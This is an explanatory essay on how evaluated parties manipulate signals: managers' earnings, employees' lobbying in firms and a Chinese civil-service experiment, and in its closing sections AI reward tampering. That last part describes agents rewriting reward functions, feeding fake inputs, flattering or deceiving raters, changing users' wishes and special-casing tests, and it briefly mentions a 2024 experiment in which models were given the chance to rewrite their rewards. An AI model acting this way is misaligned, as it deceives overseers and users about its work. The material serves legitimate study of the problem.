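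Jensen also relied on a finding by McConnell and Muscarella that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment. Stein's model predicts this too. If managers accept only projects that return at least 37.5 per cent, an announcement that they have found one is very good news for shareholders. The rise in price is therefore not evidence that managers invest enough.

Stein gives the suggestive case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology firms. At first, those firms' losses didn't appear in Analog Devices' reported earnings. A 1985 change in accounting standards required the company to include them. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. This fits the theory, but a single company could have had many other reasons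 to cut back.

### When the evaluator can correct for manipulation

Stein's investors estimate natural earnings correctly for three reasons. They know how many shares managers sell and what borrowing costs the firm, so they can work out how much managers will borrow. They know exactly how much a given amount of borrowing changes earnings. They also make the calculation and act on it, which the entrants in the laboratory often failed to do.

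Investors can't correct accurately for manipulation if the manager hides a motive for it. Suppose one manager secretly plans to sell 20 per cent of their shares this year, while investors still assume 4 per cent. The condition now gives c′(b) = 2.75, and the manager borrows $66 million instead of $11 million. Investors mistake the extra $55 million for better business. They raise their forecast by $27.5 million a year, and the firm's market value rises by $275 million. The manager sells most of the shares at a price that is far too high.

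Stein's setting also lets only one side manipulate. When several parties can shift each other's evidence, each one's best action depends on what the others believe, what they believe about others' beliefs, and so on without end. *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others* (Babichenko, 2026) finds an exact equilibrium for a class of such games by having players estimate the underlying random shocks. The solution includes an "information wedge", which measures how much a player gains from a small shift in an opponent's beliefs.

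### When some agents are better at gaming

Investors will soon learn that some managers have hidden motives, even if they can't tell which ones. They can then subtract only the average amount of manipulation, so whatever a manager adds beyond the average looks the same as quality.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this problem by giving each agent two hidden traits. The first is the natural action, which is what the agent would do if nobody were judging, and the evaluator usually cares about this trait. The second is gaming ability, which determines how easily the agent can raise the signal above that level. A credit score, for example, reflects both how reliably someone repays debts and how much they know about improving credit scores.

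*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains that manipulation need not destroy information if agents differ only in quality and not in the second trait. When better agents also find it easier to raise the signal, there is an equilibrium in which each level of quality produces a different signal, so the evaluator can infer quality from the signal.

Return to the programmers. Let x be a score, η the programmer's quality and γ their gaming ability. Each programmer gains s for every point by which the manager's estimate of their quality rises, so s measures the stakes. Adding g points by gaming costs g²/(2γ). One more point raises the manager's estimate by φ, which is worth sφ, and its marginal cost is g/γ. The programmer therefore adds g = sφγ points, and the score is

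x = η + sφγ

Suppose quality and gaming ability are normally distributed and unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of scores is 100 from quality plus 100s²φ² from gaming. The signal weight is quality's share of the total:

φ = 1 / (1 + s²φ²)

Higher stakes make programmers game more, which lowers φ. A lower φ makes gaming less rewarding, but not by enough to undo the effect.

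One programmer is 10 points better than average in quality and average at gaming, while another is average in quality and 10 points better than average at gaming. The table shows their scores and the manager's estimates of their quality, both relative to the average programmer.

| Stakes (s) | Signal weight (φ) | Score: better programmer | Score: better gamer | Estimated quality: better programmer | Estimated quality: better gamer |
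|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.8 | +10 | +5 | +8 | +4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +10 | +10 | +5 | +5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | +10 | +20 | +2 | +4 |

At low stakes the manager ranks the two programmers correctly. At s = 2 they look identical, and at s = 10 the manager prefers the wrong one. The manager reasons correctly throughout, and the estimates are right on average across all programmers. But the variance remaining in the manager's beliefs about quality rises from 20 to 50 and then to 80, out of an original 100.

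The main result of *Muddled Information* is that as stakes rise, or as the signal becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. Frankel and Kartik point out that sharing data can raise the stakes. If a second employer starts using the same test scores, programmers have more to gain from a high score, so the scores become less informative for the first employer too. An evaluator who can commit to underusing the scores can limit this loss of information.

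Whether muddling is harmful depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap in scores between high- and low-income students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university, possibly because preparation reflects persistence or family support that also helps there.

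### Executives and earnings targets

Signal jamming is hard to study because outsiders can't observe the actions that matter most. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked the people who take them. They e-mailed a survey to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York in November 2003. They received 401 usable company responses, about one for every ten people they approached, and interviewed 20 executives in more depth.

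About 80 per cent of the survey's respondents said that a company that seemed likely to miss its quarterly earnings target would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five per cent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, and only 8 per cent said it would alter accounting assumptions. In answer to another question, 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value for smoother earnings.

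Graham and colleagues also asked executives about a specific project that would return 16 per cent at a company whose cost of capital was 12 per cent, but would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. The project was worth doing, and equally valuable whether or not the company met analysts' forecasts. On average, executives put the probability of going ahead at 80 per cent if the company would still meet the forecast, and 59 per cent if the project would make it miss by 10 cents.

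The executives' motives fit both Stein's theory and the theory of career concerns. More than 80 per cent said that meeting targets helps to maintain or raise the share price, and 77 per cent mentioned managers' external reputations. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Only 40 per cent mentioned employees' bonuses.

The finance chiefs interviewed come close to describing a signal-jamming equilibrium. Several said that "you have to start with the premise that every company manages earnings". Investors therefore assume that a healthy company could have found an extra cent or two. If a company misses its target, they suspect that it has used up its reserves and has serious hidden problems. A company that stopped managing its earnings would look like one in trouble, as would a manager in Stein's model who stopped borrowing.

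In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal describe a prominent firm that had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them. The firm went ahead with only two because its finance chief was worried about missing the next few quarters' targets. The researchers assert that companies destroy more value this way than the well-known accounting frauds of the period did, but a survey of intentions can't establish that.

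The survey is good evidence that executives see a trade-off between reported earnings and value, and that many are willing to make it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much value they give up. Most of the people approached did not reply, and those who did reported beliefs rather than actions. The survey also came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

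### Cuts that may carry information

Studies of actual investment find a similar effect but suggest smaller losses. The working paper *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022; revised June 2026) cites several studies in which investment fell after outside events made managers care more about the short term, but it finds little large-scale evidence that this behaviour greatly reduces firms' long-term value. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), one of the few studies to measure the loss, found that it was modest.

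Aghamolla and colleagues argue that some of the cuts are signalling rather than jamming. In their model, a firm's share price falls, and only its manager knows whether the damage is temporary or lasting. Cutting research spending raises reported earnings but costs the firm future profits. The cut does less harm to firms whose problems are temporary, so they have a stronger incentive to make it, and investors can learn something from the higher earnings. The firm still invests too little, but its share price becomes more accurate. A firm with very strong earnings doesn't need to cut.

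Aghamolla and colleagues tested the idea on a scandal that began in September 2003, when regulators accused a number of US mutual fund companies of illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, and the funds had to sell shares in firms that had done nothing wrong. The researchers measured each firm's exposure to a temporary fall in share price by the fraction of its stock that these funds owned. They then looked for quarters in which a firm cut its research spending and met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by at most one cent a share.

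On average, firms narrowly met forecasts by cutting research in 11.2 per cent of cases. A one-standard-deviation increase in ownership by the accused funds raised the probability by 16.4 percentage points. It did not lead firms to beat forecasts by a wide margin through research cuts or to use more accounting adjustments. Among firms with more of this ownership, those that narrowly met forecasts by cutting research had better share-price reactions to their earnings announcements, even after allowing for the size of the earnings surprise. They also had higher returns over the next three years than matched firms.

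The reactions to announcements are the more convincing evidence of signalling, because in Stein's equilibrium investors would already have allowed for the cuts. The long-run returns are harder to interpret, because the firms chosen for comparison were more likely to have suffered lasting damage and would probably have done worse whether or not anyone learned anything from the research cuts.

Despite these findings, Stein could still be right about other firms, and even about these ones. Aghamolla and colleagues also found more research cuts at firms owned by funds that had to start reporting their holdings more often, a change that increases short-term pressure, and the scandal had a stronger effect at those firms. Stein regarded signalling and signal jamming as complementary, since a manager may have private information to convey and hidden investments to cut at the same time. An outsider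 who sees only that a company cut its research budget and beat its forecast by a cent can't easily tell which explanation applies.

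## Influence activities, or lobbying the person who decides

Investors in Stein's model see a company only through its accounts, so managers can sway them only by changing the figures. Inside an organisation, employees can often deal directly with the person who decides, and their efforts to sway that person are called influence activities. The payroll programmer, for example, can ask the manager for a promotion, prepare an impressive presentation or volunteer for the manager's favourite project.

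Unlike signal jamming, influence can work even when the manager sees it happening. The manager may know exactly how long the programmer spent on the presentation and still learn something from it. The manager also must choose whom to promote or which project to fund, and a bad choice can cost the firm far more than the programmer's time.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory partly to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Their chapter in Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990) starts from an old puzzle. If two firms merge, the new head office could let both run as before and step in only where that would help. The merged firm should then do at least as well as the two separate ones. By the same reasoning, one giant firm could run the whole economy at least as well as a market does.

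Milgrom and Roberts reply that no head office can limit itself to helpful interventions. A head office that can intervene can do so badly, and some employees will gain from bad interventions and try to bring them about. In late 1980 Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate, bought the Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses. A Tenneco executive said the company had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone", and within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its management and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that employees in other divisions wanted Houston's pay, which made the exception hard to keep, but they allow that Tenneco's executives may simply have misjudged the effect of cutting it.

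Economists had already described similar waste around governments, where companies spend money lobbying for tariffs and monopolies. Milgrom and Roberts expect lobbying around anyone with the power to decide, in a firm as well as in a government.

### What influence costs

Milgrom and Roberts count three kinds of influence cost. One is the time and ingenuity that employees put into persuasion instead of work. Candidates for promotion build up their credentials at the expense of their current jobs, and other employees try to find out which decisions are coming and how to shape them. Some of this effort is defensive. After a merger, the head of a well-paid division has to be ready to explain why its bonuses shouldn't go into a common pool. No outsider could have forced that question on the division when it was a separate firm.

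Influence also leads to worse decisions when employees hold back or distort what they know. The US Congress relies on the armed forces for information about military spending and understands that they may have reasons to slant it. But it cannot tell real concern for national security from officers' ambitions and rivalry between the services. Even if Congress understood everyone's motives, it would still have to guess what the officers knew.

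The rules that organisations adopt to limit lobbying also do harm, so an organisation may lose a lot even when nobody lobbies. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue, so professors have less to gain by complaining that another school is better funded. This makes it harder for the university to move money to a school that could use it better. Similarly, executives who refuse to hear from the people a decision affects will make some decisions without information those people could have given them.

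Influence costs are separate from the harm that people in authority do on their own initiative. A park commissioner may turn an empty lot into a park because a cousin owns the building next door, and a manager may interfere because he feels that managers are paid to manage. Officials may also demand bribes. A bribe only moves money from one person to another, so Milgrom and Roberts say the main loss comes from the decisions officials distort to reward those who pay or punish those who refuse.

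An organisation could in principle avoid these harms by appointing honest, sensible people and giving them a reason to care about results. It would still face influence costs, because employees can waste time trying to persuade even an honest and competent evaluator.

### Why an honest evaluator listens

Managers could try to ignore or punish attempts at influence. Milgrom and Roberts assume that organisations already do this wherever they can, and they use five premises to argue that it often fails.

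1. Someone has the authority to decide a matter after seeing the evidence.
2. Employees care about the outcome because it affects their pay, careers or working lives.
3. The decision maker needs information that those same employees hold.
4. By the time of the decision, the employees have already spent their effort on influence, and nobody can give it back.
5. No contract can bind the decision maker to disregard what they have learned.

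Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, assume that only members of the organisation with a personal stake in a decision have direct access to facts that matter for it. A manager who refuses to hear from anyone with a stake therefore has no direct source for those facts.

Suppose the manager announces in January that lobbying will have no effect on a decision due in December. In December a programmer gives the manager a well-prepared case containing some useful facts. The programmer neglected other work to prepare it, but ignoring the facts won't recover that work and will make the decision worse, so a manager who cares about the firm will use them. The programmers can work this out in January, so they disbelieve the announcement and lobby anyway.

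Economists call a plan like the manager's dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the planner will want to abandon it when it is time to carry it out. Part of the difficulty is that the manager cares about making a good decision. A lazy or stubborn manager who didn't mind making a poor one would find it easier to ignore a programmer's case, so the programmers would have less reason to prepare one.

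The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Employees won't lobby over a decision that makes no difference to them, and a manager who can get the facts from a reliable instrument doesn't need to hear from them. The premise about binding promises is the most doubtful in practice. A firm that promotes people every year has a reputation to protect, and it may lose the trust of all later candidates if it breaks its word once. But reputation is a weak substitute for a contract here, because employees can rarely tell whether a manager disregarded something they said.

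### A contest for promotion

Milgrom and Roberts's main example is promotion. Suppose two programmers, each with five spare hours, are competing to become team leader, a post worth 20 to each of them. An hour spent on extra output earns a bonus of 1. An hour spent building credentials, such as collecting certificates or preparing a talk for senior staff, raises that programmer's chance of promotion by 8 percentage points and lowers the rival's by the same amount.

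An hour on credentials is therefore worth 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, compared with 1 for an hour of output, so both programmers put all five hours into credentials. Their efforts cancel out, so each still has a 50 per cent chance of promotion, and the firm has lost ten hours of output.

The table gives each programmer's expected reward, adding the bonus to the value of the chance of promotion.

| How the programmers spend five hours | Promotion worth 20 | Promotion worth 12 |
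|---|---|---|
| Both produce | 15 each | 11 each |
| One builds credentials, the other produces | 18 and 7 | 10.8 and 6.2 |
| Both build credentials | 10 each | 6 each |

When the promotion is worth 20, each programmer gains more from building credentials than from producing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built them. When it is worth 12, an hour on credentials brings only 0.96, less than the bonus of 1 for an hour's work, so both go back to producing. The switch comes at 12.5, where 8 per cent of the promotion's value equals that bonus.

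Both programmers gain from the smaller prize, since each can expect 11 instead of 10. The firm could shrink the prize by narrowing the pay gap between programmers and team leaders. But Milgrom and Roberts warn that under such policies, valued employees may leave for better pay elsewhere and less qualified people may end up in important jobs.

The owner might prefer to keep the prize at 20 and promise it to whichever programmer produces more. If the programmers believed the promise, and an hour of output raised the chance of promotion by the same 8 points, that hour would be worth 2.6 to them and an hour spent on credentials would be worth nothing. The owner could then offer a large prize and still get the hours of output.

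Suppose, however, that at the end of the year one programmer has produced slightly more, but the other's credentials suggest they would be a better team leader and bring the firm an extra 30. The year's output is complete, so keeping the promise would cost the firm 30 and gain it nothing this year. Milgrom and Roberts expect decision makers in this position to break the promise and promote the person who looks best qualified. Programmers who foresee this will build credentials from the start.

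If the firm fixed the promotion rule in advance, it would get more output during the year but would sometimes choose the wrong leader. How much that matters depends on what the firm can learn from the credentials. In the table it learns nothing from them, because both candidates collect the same number.

### When lobbying is informative

Milgrom and Roberts say that influence can benefit an organisation, and *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies what a decision maker can learn from people with a stake in the result. They accept that an evaluator can sometimes allow for distorted reports, as Stein's investors did for borrowing, and still reach an efficient decision. This fails when the evaluator doesn't know the employees' motives, or when the information is too complicated for the evaluator to correct for the distortion, as with Congress and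 the armed forces.

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, goes further in defending lobbying, arguing that a firm can gain by requiring it even when the lobbying itself produces nothing. In the model, a division manager proposes a project that needs money from head office. The manager enjoys running a bigger division and so wants the money whatever the project's quality, but enjoys running it more when the project does well. At first nobody knows how good the project is, but the manager can find out through effort that head office cannot see.

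Head office announces that it will approve the project only if the manager does a certain amount of tedious lobbying, such as attending meetings and preparing detailed financial analyses. Let b be the manager's private benefit from the project and c the personal burden of the required lobbying. A manager who knows the project's quality will lobby only if b is at least c, so head office can infer from the lobbying that the project is fairly good.

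The hurdle also affects whether the manager investigates. If c is below the average value of b, an uninformed manager will lobby anyway. Investigating then saves the manager from fighting for a poor project. The average saving is the mean of max(c − b, 0), which increases with the hurdle. If c is above the average of b, an uninformed manager won't lobby. Investigating then helps by revealing the rare project worth fighting for, and a higher hurdle makes this less valuable. The incentive to investigate is therefore greatest when c equals the average of b.

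A hypothetical example shows why head office may set the hurdle higher than seems sensible. A project is equally likely to be one of four types, and the manager's benefit from it is measured as the most hours the manager would be willing to spend lobbying for it.

| Project | Manager's benefit (hours) | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | −$900,000 |
| Fair | 30 | $100,000 |
| Good | 50 | $300,000 |
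| Excellent | 110 | $500,000 |

With a hurdle of 20 hours, an informed manager would lobby for every profitable project and no others. But investigating takes eight hours and would save only ten hours of lobbying in one case out of four, or 2.5 hours on average. The manager therefore lobbies for every project without investigating, and the firm earns nothing on average.

If the hurdle is 40 hours, investigating saves 30 hours on a poor project and 10 on a fair one, an average of 10 hours across all four types of project. The manager now investigates and lobbies only for good and excellent projects. The firm gains $200,000 on average but forgoes fair projects, which would have added $25,000. Laux describes this trade-off between getting the manager to gather information and making the best use of it afterwards.

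The hurdle is still useful when the firm can pay bonuses. In a version of the model where the manager cares only about money, the firm has to pay the manager to admit that a project isn't worth funding, or the manager would propose every project. A hurdle also discourages careless proposals, so the firm can pay less for that admission.

Laux's result depends on the manager gaining more from better projects. In the promotion contest, both programmers want the job equally, whatever their talent for leadership, so nobody can tell from the hours they spend lobbying which of them would lead better.

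Laux also assumes that head office keeps to the hurdle it announced. In the example, if a manager investigated and has already put in 31 hours, the project must be good or excellent, so head office would be tempted to approve it immediately. But if managers expected approval after 31 hours, investigating would save them only 5.5 hours on average, so they would stop investigating. Lobbying can give the firm useful information, but Laux's way of getting it requires the kind of commitment that Milgrom and Roberts think organisations struggle to make.

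### An experiment in the Chinese civil service

Economists had little rigorous evidence on influence activities until de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran a large field experiment with two provincial governments in China, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. Lobbying is hard to study because employees hide it, and because an observer who sees someone making tea for the boss can't tell whether the motive is ambition or friendliness.

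The experiment made use of the fact that Chinese public bodies, unusually, have two leaders of equal rank, one from the Communist Party and one in charge of administration. A national programme called "3+1 Supports" hires more than 30,000 graduates a year on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Both leaders give each recruit work, but only one evaluates them, and the recruit normally knows which. A good evaluation helps a recruit get a permanent government job, which most recruits badly want.

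In 2017 de Janvry and colleagues randomly chose which of two supervisors would evaluate each of 3,785 recruits. They told two-thirds of the recruits at the start of the year which supervisor it would be, and told the rest only that a draw at the end of the year would decide. They did not tell the supervisors in either group which of them would evaluate the recruit. At the end of the year they collected ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, from both supervisors and up to five colleagues.

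The evaluator was chosen at random, so evaluators and non-evaluators should have given the same ratings on average if recruits had treated them alike. According to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers, evaluators rated recruits 0.22 points higher than non-evaluators did when recruits knew who the evaluator was, and 0.02 points higher when they did not.

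The published paper reports a regression that controls for county, job type and year of entry. When recruits knew which supervisor was the evaluator, switching the role from one supervisor to the other changed the gap between their ratings by 0.311 points, with a standard error of 0.082. This figure counts the evaluator's advantage twice, because one supervisor gains it and the other loses it, so the advantage is about 0.16 points, a little less than the raw averages suggest. When recruits didn't know which supervisor was the evaluator, the estimate was −0.097, with a standard error of 0.121, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

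The recruits had good reason to care more about the evaluator's opinion than the other supervisor's. Each extra point from the evaluator was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the chance of a permanent job, while the other supervisor's rating had no clear effect. The provinces thus kept their promise to disregard the other supervisor's rating, even though it might well have been informative. De Janvry and colleagues point out that a government running the same scheme every year needs later recruits to believe its promise, which suggests that reputation can sometimes support the commitments that Milgrom and Roberts doubted.

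### Favours, or work the boss can see

A higher rating doesn't show what recruits did to earn it. De Janvry and colleagues separate productive influence, such as working harder on tasks that the evaluator assigns or notices, from non-productive influence, such as flattery, running personal errands or picking up the evaluator's children from school. They count bribes as non-productive influence, although Milgrom and Roberts treat bribery as a separate problem.

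The evidence for productive influence is fairly direct. When recruits knew which supervisor would evaluate them, they reported that 3 percentage points more of their tasks came from that supervisor, and they were 7 points more likely to say that their most important task came from that supervisor. They also improved more in areas that the supervisor valued. None of these patterns appeared when recruits didn't know who would evaluate them. Much of the influence was therefore real work in the wrong proportions, like the work of the programmer who perfects whatever the tests cover.

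There is much less evidence of flattery and favours. Recruits who knew their evaluator were 3 percentage points more likely to call relations with their supervisors the hardest part of the job. This may reflect such behaviour, but it could have other explanations. De Janvry and colleagues take no firm position on how common flattery and favours were.

The experiment can also help separate lobbying from favouritism that starts with the boss. Evaluators from the same county as a recruit gave ratings 0.19 points higher when the recruit knew who the evaluator was. When the recruit didn't know, the estimated effect of sharing a county was slightly negative and statistically insignificant. Evaluators in that group could still tell where recruits came from, so a simple preference for people from home should have raised ratings there too. Shared origins seem to have helped mainly by making the evaluator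 easier to win over.

The evaluator's advantage was almost the same whether or not supervisors had known their role before they finished their ratings. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that evaluators behaved differently because they found out about their role from the recruits. In the group where recruits knew who would evaluate them, about 65 per cent of supervisors said they were unaware of their role until they had finished their ratings.

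### Whether masking reduces influence or spreads it

Keeping the evaluator's identity secret, which de Janvry and colleagues call masking, also seems to have improved the recruits' work. The recruits' colleagues gave an average rating of 5.34 under masking and 5.12 without it, according to VoxDev. The published paper's regression estimates follow.

| Measure | Change under masking | Standard error |
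|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating | +0.217 | 0.035 |
| Evaluator's rating | +0.049 | 0.055 |
| Other supervisor's rating | +0.215 | 0.059 |
| Monthly pay, all recruits (yuan) | +48.81 | 22.41 |
| Monthly pay, nurses (yuan) | +115.54 | 61.94 |

The rise in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Basic pay was fixed, so the pay differences come from bonuses for things like overtime. For nurses, the increase in pay equals nearly six extra night shifts a month, but the estimate covers only 193 people and is imprecise. The evaluator's rating barely changed, probably because evaluators received better ordinary work but less special attention. Promotion rates also hardly changed.

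About a quarter of the recruits left the study before the final survey, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. The share who left was no higher under masking, and the main ratings results remained when de Janvry and colleagues allowed for possible bias from these departures.

Masking could have worked in two ways. Recruits may have given up on influence and returned to ordinary work, or they may have started courting both supervisors. In de Janvry and colleagues' model, the recruit's reward before subtracting the cost of effort is

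αX + s₁(x₁ + u₁) + s₂(x₂ + u₂)

where X is ordinary work that both supervisors value and α is the weight they give it. For each supervisor, x is work that only that supervisor sees or assigns, u is flattery and favours, and s is the chance that this supervisor will be the evaluator. When the recruit knows the evaluator, one s is 1 and the other is 0. Under masking both are one half, so an hour spent pleasing either supervisor brings half as much as it did before, while an hour of ordinary work brings the same. Recruits therefore do more ordinary work and less influencing in total.

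This prediction need not hold if supervisors tire of attention. Suppose that after h hours spent pleasing a known evaluator, the next hour is worth 10 − h. If an hour of ordinary work is worth 4, a recruit spends six hours on a known evaluator. When masking makes two supervisors equally likely to be the evaluator, each hour spent on either is worth half as much, so the recruit spends two hours on each, or four in total. But if an hour of ordinary work is worth 2, the recruit spends eight hours on a known evaluator and six on each of two possible ones, so masking increases the total from eight hours to twelve. De Janvry and colleagues show that their predictions survive some other ways of scoring recruits, but acknowledge that the predictions require ordinary work and influence to be close enough substitutes.

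The evidence suggests that influence fell in this case. Colleagues' ratings of recruits rose, even though recruits had no obvious reason to court colleagues, most of whom had permanent jobs and whose opinions didn't count. Some of the rise could reflect relief rather than better work, because colleagues may think less of someone who openly courts the boss. But that wouldn't explain the higher bonuses, which depend on things like attendance. Recruits under masking were also less likely to name relations with their supervisors as their main difficulty, though one would expect the opposite if they had two bosses to flatter instead of one. The experiment didn't measure favours directly, so it gives good evidence that useful work increased but weaker evidence that flattery decreased.

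Masking removes only the advantage of pleasing one particular person. If both supervisors like deference, or both are impressed by long hours at a desk, recruits gain as much from that behaviour with masking as without it. The model rules this out by assuming that whatever both supervisors value is useful to the organisation.

Masking also works best when the possible evaluators judge the work equally well. De Janvry and colleagues note that masking might not improve performance if one supervisor is clearly better at assessing the work and the organisation can identify that supervisor and commit to using them.

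## Reward tampering and rater manipulation in AI systems

A recruit in the Chinese experiment could get a better rating only by influencing a supervisor's opinion. The evaluator of an AI system is often a computer program, and a system with access to the computer running that program might be able to change the program's code.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. They describe a reward process with up to three parts: a reward function that turns information about the world into a number, a mechanism such as a camera that supplies the information, and a way for people to update the function. The agent's observed reward is the number it receives. Its intended reward is the number it would receive if the function matched the task its designers intended. Reward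 tampering is inappropriate influence on this process that weakens or breaks the connection between reward and task.

### Tampering with the function or its inputs

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two types of tampering, one of which is reward function tampering, where the agent interferes with the reward function itself. Designers usually assume that the agent will not interfere with the function's code or with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers when its actions make either assumption false.

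Directly changing the reward function's code or output is sometimes called wireheading. Everitt and colleagues compare it to experiments in which rats forgot to eat because they kept pressing a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains. Feedback tampering is a less direct form of reward function tampering, in which the agent leaves the code alone but influences the human feedback that trains or updates the reward function.

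In input tampering, the reward function stays the same but receives misleading information. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

The payroll programmer could rewrite the tests, which would be reward function tampering. Persuading the manager to drop the hard tests would be feedback tampering, a type of reward function tampering. Editing the test report before the manager opens it would be input tampering.

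### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent benefits from tampering. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards, and circles represent everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow shows what the agent knows when it makes a decision. The agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. Such an event must therefore lie on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward.

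Designers want the agent to influence its reward by changing the state of the world. An agent that can tamper with the reward function can also influence its reward by changing the function used at the next step. An agent that can tamper with the function's inputs can do so by changing how the world appears to the function, and therefore what the function observes.

An agent can have an incentive to tamper only if the corresponding chain is present, but the chain does not guarantee the incentive. For instance, an agent whose reward function already gives the highest reward in every situation would gain nothing by changing it. Training designs that remove this incentive mostly work by breaking the chain.

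### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem in a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

R = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings D and K can each be +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are D = +1 and K = −1, but by mistake the agent starts with both reversed. A person on one square corrects both settings when the agent walks over that square. Two other squares control the settings, and stepping on one of them reverses the sign of D or K. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the person or step on the control squares.

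Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward per step once the agent has finished moving them.

| Plan | D | K | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the person and collect the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the person and collect the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the person, reverse D and collect everything | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

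An agent that maximises observed reward will choose the last plan if it has enough time. If reversing D and fetching the diamond delay the rewards by five steps, the agent gives up 10 points compared with collecting only the rocks. It then gains one extra point per step, so its total is higher if more than ten steps remain.

The second and third plans are both tampering because each breaks one of the designers' assumptions. If the designers had made the same mistake in a grid with no person and no control squares, the agent would still collect the two rocks, but this would only be reward gaming because the agent did nothing to the rule. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering from a standard description of states, actions and rewards without also knowing which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it.

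Another version of the grid allows input tampering. The agent and the reward function see the same four squares at a time. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like someone taping small pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The fakes also make it harder for the agent to see its way, which gives it some reason to keep the view accurate. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate view.

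### Where human raters fit

People can play different roles in the reward process. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings train a reward model, which acts as the reward function. A system that changes how raters judge is therefore interfering with the feedback. If developers instead reward a chatbot directly whenever a user clicks a thumbs-up button, the user is the reward function. Lying to the user about what the chatbot did would then corrupt the function's inputs, while changing the user's mood or wishes would alter the function itself.

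Everitt and colleagues mention a suggestion that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as reward tampering by systems already in use, if it is true and the algorithms are supposed to provide useful content.

A system can also manipulate a rater without tampering, by exploiting a weakness the rater already had. In the diagrams, tampering with the reward function at one step changes the function at the next. This suggests distinguishing the two cases by checking whether the rater would now score unrelated work differently.

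### Cases near the boundary with gaming

Some raters give higher marks to an answer that begins with a compliment. If they mark later answers by the same standard as before, the system has gamed a fixed flaw in their judgement. But if the compliments win their goodwill and they start to mark weak answers more generously, the system has changed the evaluator, which is feedback tampering.

A persuasive wrong answer is rater manipulation if the rater believes and rewards it. Whether it is also tampering depends on how it persuades. A system that writes confidently because raters trust confident writing is gaming them, but inventing a quotation to support its answer is closer to input tampering because it gives raters false evidence.

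Special-casing a test, such as returning stored answers to the payroll tests, usually counts as gaming, but Everitt and colleagues' definition of input tampering arguably covers it. They loosely define the relationship between a fact and an input by how the input would change if the fact did. Correcting a calculation in payroll software normally changes the test results, but it has no effect if the software returns stored answers, so the results no longer depend on the software's quality. Everitt and colleagues don't settle the question, because they exclude gaming from reward tampering at one point and later call input tampering a variety of gaming.

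Editing a test is the clearest case of tampering if the test determines the agent's reward and the agent doesn't have permission to change it. A programmer whose job includes replacing outdated tests isn't tampering by replacing one.

Changing what the user wants can be tampering even if everything the system says is true. If a chatbot persuades someone to smoke and then gets better ratings because that person enjoys smoking, it has altered the source of its own reward. But a chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit has also changed what someone wants, and a health adviser is supposed to do that. Designers can use the theory to separate these cases only after they have decided which changes are part of the task.

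### Experiments from 2024

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought that AI agents mostly lacked the ability to seriously tamper with their rewards. Three years later, Denison and colleagues tested language models for reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, some of which rewarded sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They then gave the models the chance to rewrite their own reward function, which none of the training had taught them to do.

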